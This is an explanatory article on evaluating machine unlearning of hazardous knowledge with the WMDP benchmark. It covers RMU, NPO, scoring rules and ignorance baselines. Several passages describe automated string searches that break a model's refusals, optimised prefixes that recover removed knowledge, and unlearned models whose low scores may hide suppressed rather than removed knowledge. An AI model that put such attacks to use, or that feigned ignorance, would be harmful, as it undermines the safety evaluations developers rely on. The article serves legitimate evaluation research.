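# Chance-level accuracy on hazardous-knowledge multiple-choice tests as a target for unlearning

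## The WMDP test and how 25% became the goal

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge while keeping the rest. It began as a response to data-protection laws in Europe and California, which gave people rights over their personal data. A company that had trained a model on such data needed a way to remove it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, created another use for unlearning. They learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. If a developer could remove that knowledge from the model, a user who got past the model's safeguards would still get nothing useful.

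Researchers often use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a multiple-choice test, to check whether unlearning has removed hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so the chance level, the average score from random guessing, is 25%. People who build unlearning methods commonly treat a fall to about 25% as the sign of success.

### The standard that 25% replaced

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something starts from two bodies of text. The forget set holds the material whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds the material whose knowledge should stay. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the usual formulation, in which further training minimises a sum of two losses:

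$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss stays low as long as the model does well on the retain set. λ sets the trade-off between the two. In the textbook case, the two sets together make up all the training data, but developers also build separate retain sets from any text that represents what they want to keep.

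The classical way to judge unlearning is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set. The reference was never trained on that material, so an unlearned model that behaves just like it has no trace of the material left to reveal. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reference on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious people. It combines several measures into one forgetting score between 0 and 1, where higher means fewer traces of the forget set. On the smallest model, with a tenth of the data to forget, the original model scored 0.09 and the retrained one 0.58. A developer who pushed for a score of 1 would therefore not have been aiming for the behavior of a model that had never learned the material.

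A retrained reference also makes it possible to compare the models' answers as well as their scores. In that experiment, negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that lowers the probability of the forget-set text relative to the original model, also reached 0.58. But a language model acting as judge rated NPO's answers as much closer in meaning to the original answers than the retrained model's were, because NPO had mostly taught the model to rephrase them.

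This standard is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, and avoiding that expense is much of the reason for unlearning. It is also unclear what to leave out of the training data. Personal data about one individual may appear in a handful of documents, but knowledge of virology is scattered across papers, textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts, and nobody can list every passage that contains some of it. Moreover, a privacy regulator may want to know whether a certain record influenced the model, but someone worried about weapons wants to know what the model can do, and a model trained without the forget set might still infer the dangerous part from related material.

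So papers tend to omit the comparison with a retrained model. Li, Wang and colleagues include a retrained model in their TOFU results but not in their WMDP results. For WMDP, the reference point is instead 25%, which can be calculated from the test's format without testing a model that lacks the knowledge.

### What WMDP asks

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the test because existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities were private, largely manual, and narrow. Outsiders could not use them to compare safeguards. They designed WMDP as a public, automatic test that would measure hazardous knowledge in a model and score the methods that try to remove it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.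 The effort cost more than $200,000.

The answer key to a public test of dangerous knowledge could itself be a manual. WMDP deals with this by asking about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge to be removed. As a harmless example, suppose that knowledge were the recipe for a prize-winning sourdough loaf. A precursor question might ask how bakers keep a sourdough starter alive, which they must do before they can make the loaf. A neighbour question would ask about a similar bread whose recipe is public. A component question would ask about one ingredient or one oven setting. Someone who fails all of these is unlikely to be able to bake the loaf.

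The WMDP questions cover research on enhancing existing pathogens, which is a precursor to designing new ones. The chemistry questions cover topics near the boundary of what is sensitive, and the cybersecurity questions cover individual components of a cyberweapon, favouring those with mainly offensive uses. Experts flagged questions that were too sensitive, and the authors removed them from the test, keeping 122 of them private for a separate check. Two further specialists reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

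Anyone comparing published scores should know that the test exists in two sizes.

| Subject | First release | Revised set |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

The version in use is the April 2024 revision, which has 3,668 questions. The maintainers fixed formatting errors and removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently and biology questions with too little potential for misuse, according to the project's code repository, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The dataset in Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* collection and the test in the conference version of the paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), are the same size. Confusion over versions persists because some copies of the paper still give 4,157 questions and describe CUT, the forerunner of the unlearning method discussed below.

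More than half of the questions in the revised set are about cybersecurity, and some of them differ in kind from the biology questions. In the first release, nearly half of the cybersecurity questions asked the model to review functions or assembly code or to analyze network packets. Such questions test skill at least as much as factual knowledge, and it is less obvious what "removing the knowledge" behind a skill would mean.

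### RMU

The WMDP paper also introduced a method for doing well on the test, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. RMU disrupts these activations when the text is hazardous and leaves them alone when it is not.

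The developer picks one layer, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, and draws a random vector **u** of length one, which stays the same throughout. For each token *t* of a text from the forget set, write *h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) for the activations of the model under training at the chosen layer. The forget loss is the squared distance between these activations and a scaled-up copy of the random vector, averaged over tokens and texts:

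$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2$$

The constant *c* controls how large the activations become. Minimising this loss drags every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, and Li and colleagues report that the unusual size of the resulting activations makes them hard for later layers to process. On text from the retain set, the loss is the squared distance from the frozen model's activations:

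$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2$$

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. It changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two just before it, which keeps the computation manageable for large models. To remove two subjects at once, the developer alternates between them, one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity.

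The forget set for biology consists of research papers, including those the authors drew the test questions from. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages on the test's topics, had a language model rate each passage for offensive technical content, and kept only those that scored 9 or 10 out of 10. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computer science, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove.

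The WMDP paper did not include chemistry in its unlearning experiments. It describes the chemistry questions as useful for measurement, but leaves open whether removing that knowledge would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. The 25% target has therefore applied only to biology and cybersecurity from the start.

Neither loss uses a test question, an answer letter or a score. RMU aims to scramble activations, and its designers expected accuracy near 25% if the scrambling worked.

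### The first results

The figures below come from the revised version of the paper, which uses RMU. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are chat models with freely downloadable weights and roughly 7 and 34 billion parameters. MMLU is a general-knowledge test in the same four-option format as WMDP, used to check that unlearning leaves other knowledge intact. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade the quality of a model's conversation. On the multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) to which it gives the highest probability.

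| Test | Zephyr-7B before RMU | Zephyr-7B after RMU | Yi-34B before RMU | Yi-34B after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (%) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (%) | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 7.65 | 7.59 |

Li and colleagues describe the WMDP scores after RMU as near random. All four scores are 3.2 to 6.2 points above 25%. RMU removed 83% to 89% of each model's original margin over random guessing. Cybersecurity scores ended closer to 25% than biology scores did, though they also started much closer.

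The three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did far worse. The best of them on biology, SCRUB, lowered the score to 43.8%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, and it could hardly hold a conversation. By comparison, RMU looked like a real advance because it lowered the hazardous-knowledge scores most of the way to chance and changed almost nothing else.

Although the averages barely changed, MMLU scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, while college biology and college computer science held up. "The WMDP Benchmark" interprets this as a sign that RMU removes too much, and blames the Wikipedia retain set, which gives the method no way to distinguish introductory virology from the dangerous kind. A side experiment on harmless subjects also shows that a score close to 25% can come with large losses in a related subject. When RMU was used to remove law from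 Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

The authors also saw that accuracy could mislead because a model may contain more knowledge than its answers show. They therefore trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from the model's activations at every layer. They used half the questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the authors concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

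This is evidence against one kind of hiding. A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum of activations can pick out, and only in activations that the model produces. RMU corrupts the activations at its chosen layer, and the corruption carries into every later layer. A probe there would find nothing even if those layers still stored the facts, which they could, because their weights are the same as in the original model. Li and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that a method that edits three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

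An attack on Yi-34B gave results consistent with those from the probes. The researchers took one question from each subject, reworded it so that the original model refused to answer, and ran an automatic search for a string of characters that would break the refusal. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The difference is striking, but it is based on only two prompts.

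### From a low score to missing knowledge

A low WMDP score is worth having because, according to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. They do not claim that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since it may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The first half of that involves two inferences, one from the score to the knowledge that the questions test, and another from that knowledge to nearby hazardous knowledge. The precursor, neighbour and component design is meant to support the second inference, and it does so fairly well as long as the questions cover what an attacker needs.

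Inferring a model's knowledge from its score assumes that the model would use any of the tested knowledge it had when picking an answer. This is reasonable for an ordinary model. Nothing in its training gave it a reason to do badly on questions about viruses, so if it does badly, ignorance is the natural explanation. Unlearning, however, alters a model in order to lower this score. The low score could then come from ignorance or from suppression, in which the knowledge stays encoded in the model but no longer shows in its answers. Li and colleagues state the inference for models in general, but the field relies on it for unlearned models, where it is weakest.

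The WMDP test does detect some hidden knowledge. Gu and colleagues examined a method that trains a model to reply that it does not know when asked about the forget set. The model often refused in open conversation, but its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed high. The test exposed knowledge that the refusals had hidden because the model had to pick an option.

The public announcement also made the claim more strongly than the paper did. The paper uses "likely" when it states the inference, describes its results as "near random", and warns that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety. The announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, says that CUT brought scores down to random chance and that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model altogether, whereas existing safeguards only teach it to refuse. In the first release, CUT reached chance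 in only one of four cases. Zephyr-7B scored 24.9% on cybersecurity but 29.3% on biology, and Yi-34B scored about 29% and 31%.

### Closer to 25%, or simply lower?

Researchers currently disagree on the target. Some want accuracy as close as possible to 25%, the score expected from random selection. Gu and colleagues, for example, explicitly say they hope for a score close to 25%. Others treat lower WMDP accuracy as always better and mark the column heading with a downward arrow.

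Some papers contain both readings. Li, Wang and colleagues write that values closer to 0.25 mean more random answers and so stronger unlearning, but their results table has the downward arrow. The ambiguity goes back to the original paper, whose main table has the arrow over the WMDP columns and a note underneath that 25% is random.

As long as every score is above 25%, ranking models by closeness to 25% gives the same order as ranking them by lowest score. This is true of all the WMDP results of Li, Wang and colleagues, which fall between 0.26 and 0.31 after unlearning. The two rules can disagree when a score falls below 25%. If one model scores 26% and another scores 18%, the first is better by closeness, since it is one point from the target and the other is seven points away. The second is better by the downward arrow, which marks lower scores as better. A developer who tunes a method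 by the arrow will continue past 25% for as long as the score keeps falling.

The two rules rest on different ideas of what the score measures. Under the downward arrow, accuracy measures remaining knowledge, so a lower score is always better. Under the closeness rule, 25% is the score expected of an ignorant model, much as 0.58 described the retrained model on TOFU, so a score can be too low as well as too high. The closeness rule seems sounder, since an ignorant model has no way to identify the right answers and avoid them. But it assumes that an ignorant model would score 25%, and some WMDP questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test.

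## Choosing how answers are scored

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model unlearned with RMU scores 14%, 30% or 39% on WMDP's biology questions, depending only on how the tester treats replies other than A, B, C or D. The tester can mark such a reply wrong, use the model's probabilities for the four letters instead, or leave the question out. Testers therefore need a rule for what counts as a model's answer before they can say how far its score is from 25%, or what a model without the knowledge would score.

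### Four scoring rules

A language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it will come next. A scoring rule turns these probabilities into a choice among the options. In the formulas below, *p* is the full prompt, which contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:" at the end. The symbol *q* stands for the question alone, and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>4</sub> stand for the full text of each option.

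Letter scoring, the rule behind the original WMDP results, takes the most probable of the four letters:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid p)$$

Li and colleagues reasoned that someone using a model through a company's interface may see its output and token probabilities, but not its internal activations. Letter scoring makes the test a forced choice, because it assigns the model an answer to every question even if the four letters together have a probability of one in a thousand.

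Top-token scoring searches the whole vocabulary *V*, which holds tens of thousands of tokens:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid p)$$

An answer counts as correct only if the correct letter is the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary. If the top token is "I", "The" or a stray symbol, the reply is invalid.

Text scoring drops the letters. The tester shows the model the question without the options and measures how probable each written-out answer is as a continuation:

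$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} \; \frac{1}{|a_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|} \log P(a_{i,t} \mid q, a_{i,<t})$$

Here |*a*<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in the answer. Without the division, long answers would tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. Text scoring also forces a choice among the answers.

Output parsing lets the model write a reply *g* and extracts a choice from it:

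$$\hat{y} = \text{parse}(g), \qquad \text{parse}(g) \in \{A, B, C, D, \text{none}\}$$

A tester who can see only a model's text has to score the answer the model writes. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, does this with a prompt that prescribes the format of the model's entire response. The score depends heavily on the parser. A strict parser accepts only a bare letter, while a lenient one also accepts a sentence that names one of the options.

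Different scoring rules can produce very different results. Suppose the question is what a baker feeds a sourdough starter, and the correct answer is B.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Probability of the text | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Salt | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0200 | −3.91 |
| B. Flour and water | 0.12 | 3 | 0.0020 | −2.07 |
| C. Olive oil | 0.08 | 2 | 0.0009 | −3.51 |
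| D. Warm milk and honey | 0.03 | 4 | 0.0012 | −1.68 |

Letter scoring picks B, which is correct, but the four letters together have only 0.28 of the next-token probability. If the most likely next token is "I", at 0.40, top-token scoring finds no valid answer. Continuing from that "I", the model writes that it would stir in a little olive oil, which a lenient parser matches to C. Text scoring picks D, or A if the tester forgets to correct for length.

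### What papers leave unsaid

The length correction comes in several versions. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the options in its evaluation harness, the open-source program that Li and colleagues and many others use to run such tests. The harness reports an uncorrected sum of log-probabilities as "acc". It does not report the average per token, because two models that split text into tokens differently could then get different scores even if they gave every text the same probability. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids that problem. However, *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* shows that the usual length correction often over-corrects and favours longer answers, as in the "milk and honey" example above. It proposes a scoring rule with an explicit prior over answer length instead.

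Papers on unlearning do not always make clear which scoring rule they used. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) defines WMDP accuracy by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in each "candidate answer". This is letter scoring if a candidate is a single letter, but text scoring with no length correction if it is the written-out option. *EvoMU* (2026) describes training and testing the model on the correct option's tokens, or on its letter, depending on the benchmark's official format.

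Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared implementations of MMLU and found that they gave widely different scores and even changed the order of the models. Anyone comparing one unlearned model's 27% with another's 31% from a different paper needs to know that both numbers came from the same scoring rule.

### One model, opposite verdicts

Changing the scoring rule mostly shifts the scores of ordinary models, but it can reverse the conclusion about unlearned ones. The clearest evidence comes from *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which compares several rules on WMDP.

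One experiment tested whether putting an automatically optimised prefix in front of the biology questions would bring back the removed knowledge. With the prefix, accuracy was 53.9% under letter scoring but only 26.3% when judged by the answers the model wrote. A tester would therefore report that unlearning had failed if they used letter scoring, but that it had withstood the prefix if they read the replies.

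Feng and colleagues conclude that the 53.9% score may overstate what the model knows, since the prefix seems to improve multiple-choice performance and little else. This is a fair warning, but 53.9% on more than a thousand questions is not luck. The information about the correct options came from the model or, as they suspect, partly from the prefix. The 26.3% score also doesn't mean that the written answers were at chance. A free reply can match none of the four options, so a model that guessed in its own words could easily score well below 25%.

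The same split appeared when the unlearned models were fine-tuned, or trained a little further. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level under letter scoring but not under text scoring, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. This may be because text scoring doesn't show the model the options. A model that can again recognise the right answer among four may still give it a low probability when it is given only the question. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", also don't make sense without the options. Text scoring is therefore a harder test, so a lack of recovery under it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it appears.

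Feng and colleagues also compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO. For each of the first 100 questions in every WMDP subject, they searched for a short added string that would make the model answer correctly. The results are success rates for that search, so they are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. The table shows the results for the subjects that the methods had targeted.

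| Task | What counts as success | RMU against the original | NPO against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | The correct letter beats the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| OPTION | The correct letter beats every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| GENERATE | The model writes out the correct answer | Lower | Higher |

NPO is almost as good as RMU on the OPTION task but worse than no unlearning at all on the GENERATE task. Even the GENERATE result depends on how it is summarized. The appendix also reports the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest string that produced it. A higher ratio means easier extraction. For biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. By this measure, NPO did make the answers harder to extract, though less so than RMU.

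CHOOSE and OPTION probably differ because some methods lower the scores of all four letters together. The correct letter can then still score higher than the other three but lower than some unrelated token. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds something similar for NPO, which drives the scores of A, B, C and D to similarly low values. Letter scoring then compares four very small numbers. A wrong choice might mean that the knowledge is gone, but it might also mean that the letters' ranking has changed or that the model can no longer produce any coherent text.

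The chemistry questions help separate these explanations, because none of the models was trained to unlearn chemistry. On CHOOSE and OPTION, the RMU model did about as well on chemistry as the original, while the NPO models did worse. Some of NPO's drop on biology may therefore come from general damage to the models.

### Replies that are not an answer

Jang and colleagues studied cases where the model does not answer with a letter. They tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models and counted a reply as valid only if the next token was exactly A, B, C or D, so refusals, explanations and gibberish were all invalid.

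For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, only about 40% of replies were valid, and accuracy on those was also about 40%. The exact figures are 36.9% and 38.7%. If *v* is the share of valid replies, *a* the accuracy on them and *c* the credit for an invalid reply, the overall score is

$$S = v\,a + (1 - v)\,c$$

| Treatment of invalid replies | RMU's accuracy on WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong (*c* = 0) | 14.3% |
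| Credit them as random guesses (*c* = 0.25) | 30.1% |
| Leave them out | 38.7% |
| Use letter scoring on every question | 30.2% |

The 14.3% score is above chance, even though it is well below 25%. When responses without a letter count as wrong, chance is *v*/4, where *v* is the share of questions on which the model gives a letter. A model that gave a letter on 36.9% of questions and chose each one at random would score 9.2%.

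The 38.7% makes it harder to call the model ignorant. The original model scored 66.5%, so on the questions it still answered with a letter, the unlearned model kept a fair part of its advantage over guessing. The wording of these questions may not trigger RMU's disruption, or the questions may be easier. The averages are not enough to tell which. They do show that a score of about 30% can combine moderate accuracy on one group of questions with pure guessing on the rest. The invalid replies seem tied to the hazardous subject, since the same model gave a valid letter on 95 of 100 general-knowledge questions.

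ELM (erasure of language memory), another unlearning method, also averaged about 30% accuracy, with valid replies about 90% of the time. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt restored its accuracy to 57.3%, while RMU showed no comparable recovery. The ELM model had therefore kept more accessible knowledge than the RMU model, although the two had nearly the same score and ELM gave valid replies more often.

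Jang and colleagues conclude that the RMU model's invalid replies are unlikely to conceal knowledge, because accuracy from the letter probabilities mostly agrees with accuracy from the outputs. Part of that agreement comes from crediting invalid replies at 25%, as the table shows. Without the credit, RMU's accuracy would be 14.3% from the outputs and 30.2% from the letter probabilities. The paper's stronger evidence is that, on the questions with invalid replies, the most probable of the four letters was correct 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give.

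This finding is limited because both measures read the model's first token. A reply that began "The answer is" and then named the right option would count as invalid. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scoring with the full written answers of models trained to follow users' instructions, and found that the first token badly misrepresented the written answer. It also raised particular doubts about questions on sensitive topics, which models are likely to refuse. WMDP consists of such questions. The results of Jang and colleagues therefore make it less likely that the letter probabilities hold a hidden answer, but they don't show what a longer reply would contain.

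### Adding "I don't know"

The standard test gives a model no way to decline, so some researchers add a fifth option that admits ignorance and count how often the model picks it. In its appendix, *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adds an option E to the biology questions that always apologizes for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%.

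A model could favour option E because of its wording, rather than because it has lost the information and recognises that. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored this experiment by the text of the options, although their main accuracy measure uses letters. Option E is a plain English sentence, while many of the other options contain technical biology terms, and NPO training makes that kind of text less probable.

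The result still helps in judging a four-option score. When another option was available, the NPO model chose A to D only about 6% of the time. Its accuracy on a test with just those four options therefore reflects how it ranks answers it would almost never choose if it had another option.

As a control, Gu and colleagues kept the fifth option in place but replaced its text, "I don't know", with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chooses "I don't know" for its meaning should not choose the irrelevant sentence. After unlearning with NPO, one eight-billion-parameter model chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 71.1% of the time. It was avoiding the first four positions or favouring the fifth, regardless of the option's text.

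They then shuffled the added option among all five positions on Zephyr-7B, where random choice would give 20%.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |

The original model rarely chose either sentence, but it chose "I don't know" more than twice as often as the sentence about the weather, so the meaning of the option made some difference. For the models unlearned with NPO and RMU, the two rates were close to each other and to chance, so most of their "I don't know" answers reflected a preference for a position in the list of options rather than an admission of ignorance.

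When Gu and colleagues fixed the option in last place, the RMU model chose it only 8.79% of the time, compared with 62.5% in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiment. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but they also scored it differently. Gu and colleagues took the choice from the model's first token, while Reisizadeh and colleagues took it from the probabilities of the option texts. Small format changes also affected the model's choices. When Gu and colleagues varied the line breaks, capitals and option labels, the RMU model's rate of choosing the fifth option had a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points across the variants, compared with 1.1 points for the original model.

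A fifth option can show that a model avoids the other four, but it is poor evidence that the model can detect gaps in its knowledge. Anyone who uses one should shuffle its position and also run the irrelevant sentence alongside it.

### What to settle before the test

A tester who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can probably find one that supports the claim. Depending on the rule, a report could accurately give the RMU model discussed above a score of 30%, which suggests almost no hazardous knowledge, or 39%, which suggests some. Testers should therefore write down the main rule before the first run.

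The main scoring rule should depend on who might misuse the model. Output parsing is closest to what an ordinary chatbot user would get. If outsiders can read the token probabilities or download the weights, the test should also include letter scoring, because they, like researchers, can compare the probabilities of the answer letters even when the model's reply is invalid. Letter scoring is also needed for comparison with the original WMDP results. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting how much knowledge leaks in each of several answer formats. A score from one format should carry little weight when the other formats give different results.

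Besides the rule itself, a report should give:

- the exact prompt, including the option labels, their order, any worked examples, and whether the options appear at all;
- the length correction, if the rule uses the text of the answers;
- the parser and the credit for invalid replies, together with the share of valid replies and the accuracy on them;
- the total probability on the four letters, if the rule is letter scoring, since a choice among four almost impossible tokens says little;
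- the original model's score under every rule, and both models' scores on a subject that the unlearning did not target.

Papers should also report the version of the testing software. Jang and colleagues report two letter-based scores for the same published RMU model on the same biology questions, 30.2% and 30.7%. The gap is about six questions out of 1,273, which matters only if someone claims that one method beats another by half a point.

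Each score should appear with its own chance level. With four options, chance is 25% for letter scoring and text scoring, or *v*/4 if invalid replies count as wrong, where *v* is the share of replies that are valid. Adding a fifth option lowers chance to 20%. The test format does not determine a chance level for free replies written without seeing the options.

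## What a model without the knowledge would score

Someone who picks letters without reading the questions scores 25% on average. A model that lacks a piece of hazardous knowledge can still use the question, the four options and everything else it learned in training. Suppose a test asks why bakers throw away part of a sourdough starter before feeding it. The options are "to cool it", "to remove the salt", "to darken it" and "to keep its size manageable while leaving enough yeast to go on growing". Someone who has never baked would probably choose the last one, because it is the longest and most specific and the others sound wrong.

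The ignorance baseline is the score of a capable model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. It equals 25% only if the questions and options give such a model no help. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the rest would score 33%, and one that could rule out two would score 50%.

Clues in the wording of a question and its options can raise a model's score far above chance. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B the multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, without first teaching it anything about those authors. It scored more than 63% on questions with six options, where random guessing gives 17%. One question asks how a Chilean novelist uses her background in her books, and each of the five wrong options includes a remark that its theme is unrelated to Chile. Easley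 and Farquhar dropped the guessable questions before using the test.

### Shortcuts in the biology questions

WMDP has a milder form of the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions.

They also showed three large models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

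All three models correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If their successes had been independent, they would all have been right on only about 179. Evidently, any strong model can guess the answers to some questions. O'Brien and colleagues label the 405 as shortcut questions and use the other 868 as a separate test, WMDP-Bio Robust.

A model that got every shortcut question right and guessed on the rest would score

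$$\frac{405 + 0.25 \times 868}{1273} = \frac{622}{1273} \approx 48.9\%$$

This score is almost twice the usual target of 25%. To score 25% on the full set, the same model would also have to do no better than guessing on the shortcut questions. It would have to lose its ability to compare options as well as its knowledge of dangerous biology.

However, 49% is probably too high an estimate for the ignorance baseline. A model can also pick the right option without seeing the question if it knows which of the four statements is true. If the options are that yeast gives off oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen or helium, someone who knows it gives off carbon dioxide can guess the question and answer it. The three models know a lot of biology, so some of their 405 correct answers may depend on the knowledge that WMDP is meant to test. Testing a model that never had that knowledge would show whether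 they do.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained such models from scratch, and these are the closest equivalent in biology to a retrained reference. The computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000.

Both filters use a list of 6,178 technical terms taken from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter removes every training document that contains at least two of the terms, which is 8% to 9% of the documents. The weak filter does the same during the main phase of training, but in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text it uses a classifier to keep flagged documents that look harmless. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that the models share every training setting and differ only in their data, so the filtering must have caused any difference in their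 scores.

| Training data | All questions (%) | Shortcut questions (%) | Robust questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

The figures for the strong filter are slightly inconsistent, since the last two imply an overall score of 39.3%. Either way, models that had little chance to learn the hazardous material score about 40% on the full biology test. This is the best available estimate of what models of this size would score without the knowledge, and it is 15 points above the usual target.

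Filtering lowered the models' accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions but only about 9 on the robust ones. If test-taking tricks alone were enough to answer the shortcut questions, filtering should have made little difference to them. They seem to measure hazardous knowledge too, and to be more sensitive to its absence than the robust questions. Leaving them out therefore discards evidence about that knowledge as well as points that models can earn through tricks.

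The robust set also contains questions that can be answered by shortcuts. It excludes only the 405 questions that all three models got right from the options alone, so it keeps many that one or two of them got right. After subtracting those 405 from each model's total, the three models still got between 27% and 34% of the robust questions right without seeing the question text. A model without the knowledge could therefore be expected to score above 25% on this set too, and the filtered models do.

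The filtered models may still know something. The term list caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a held-out sample, but a news story or a lecture could convey the same facts with less jargon. In that case, a model with none of the knowledge would score below 40%. Filtering may also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, but unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the filtered models' poor performance. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had filtered with the same term list. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

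A further test, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, suggests that the filters let little knowledge through. It uses text scoring with a correction for length, and it keeps 1,076 of the original questions, omitting 197 that make no sense without the options. The filtered models score 24% and 27%. The length correction could have reintroduced one shortcut, because it tends to favour long answers and the right answer is often the longest, but scores this close to 25% show no sign of that.

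The cloze questions are hard even for models that have the knowledge. The unfiltered model scores only 36%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gets 72% on the full multiple-choice test, scores 46%. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from chance, so a model could keep a fair amount of knowledge and still score close to 25%.

According to EleutherAI's blog post, the best filters bring WMDP biology scores close to random chance. This is true for the cloze questions, but not for the full or robust set of multiple-choice questions.

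### Scoring lower than an ignorant model

The same project tested a suppression method, circuit breaking, on the unfiltered model. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. It trains the model until those activations point in a direction unrelated to the original, while keeping activations on harmless text the same. A stronger variant adds latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations during training to draw out hazardous answers and then trains the model not to give them. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the published models, gives exact scores, which differ from the paper's by less than a point.

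| Model | Robust questions (%) | Cloze questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 |
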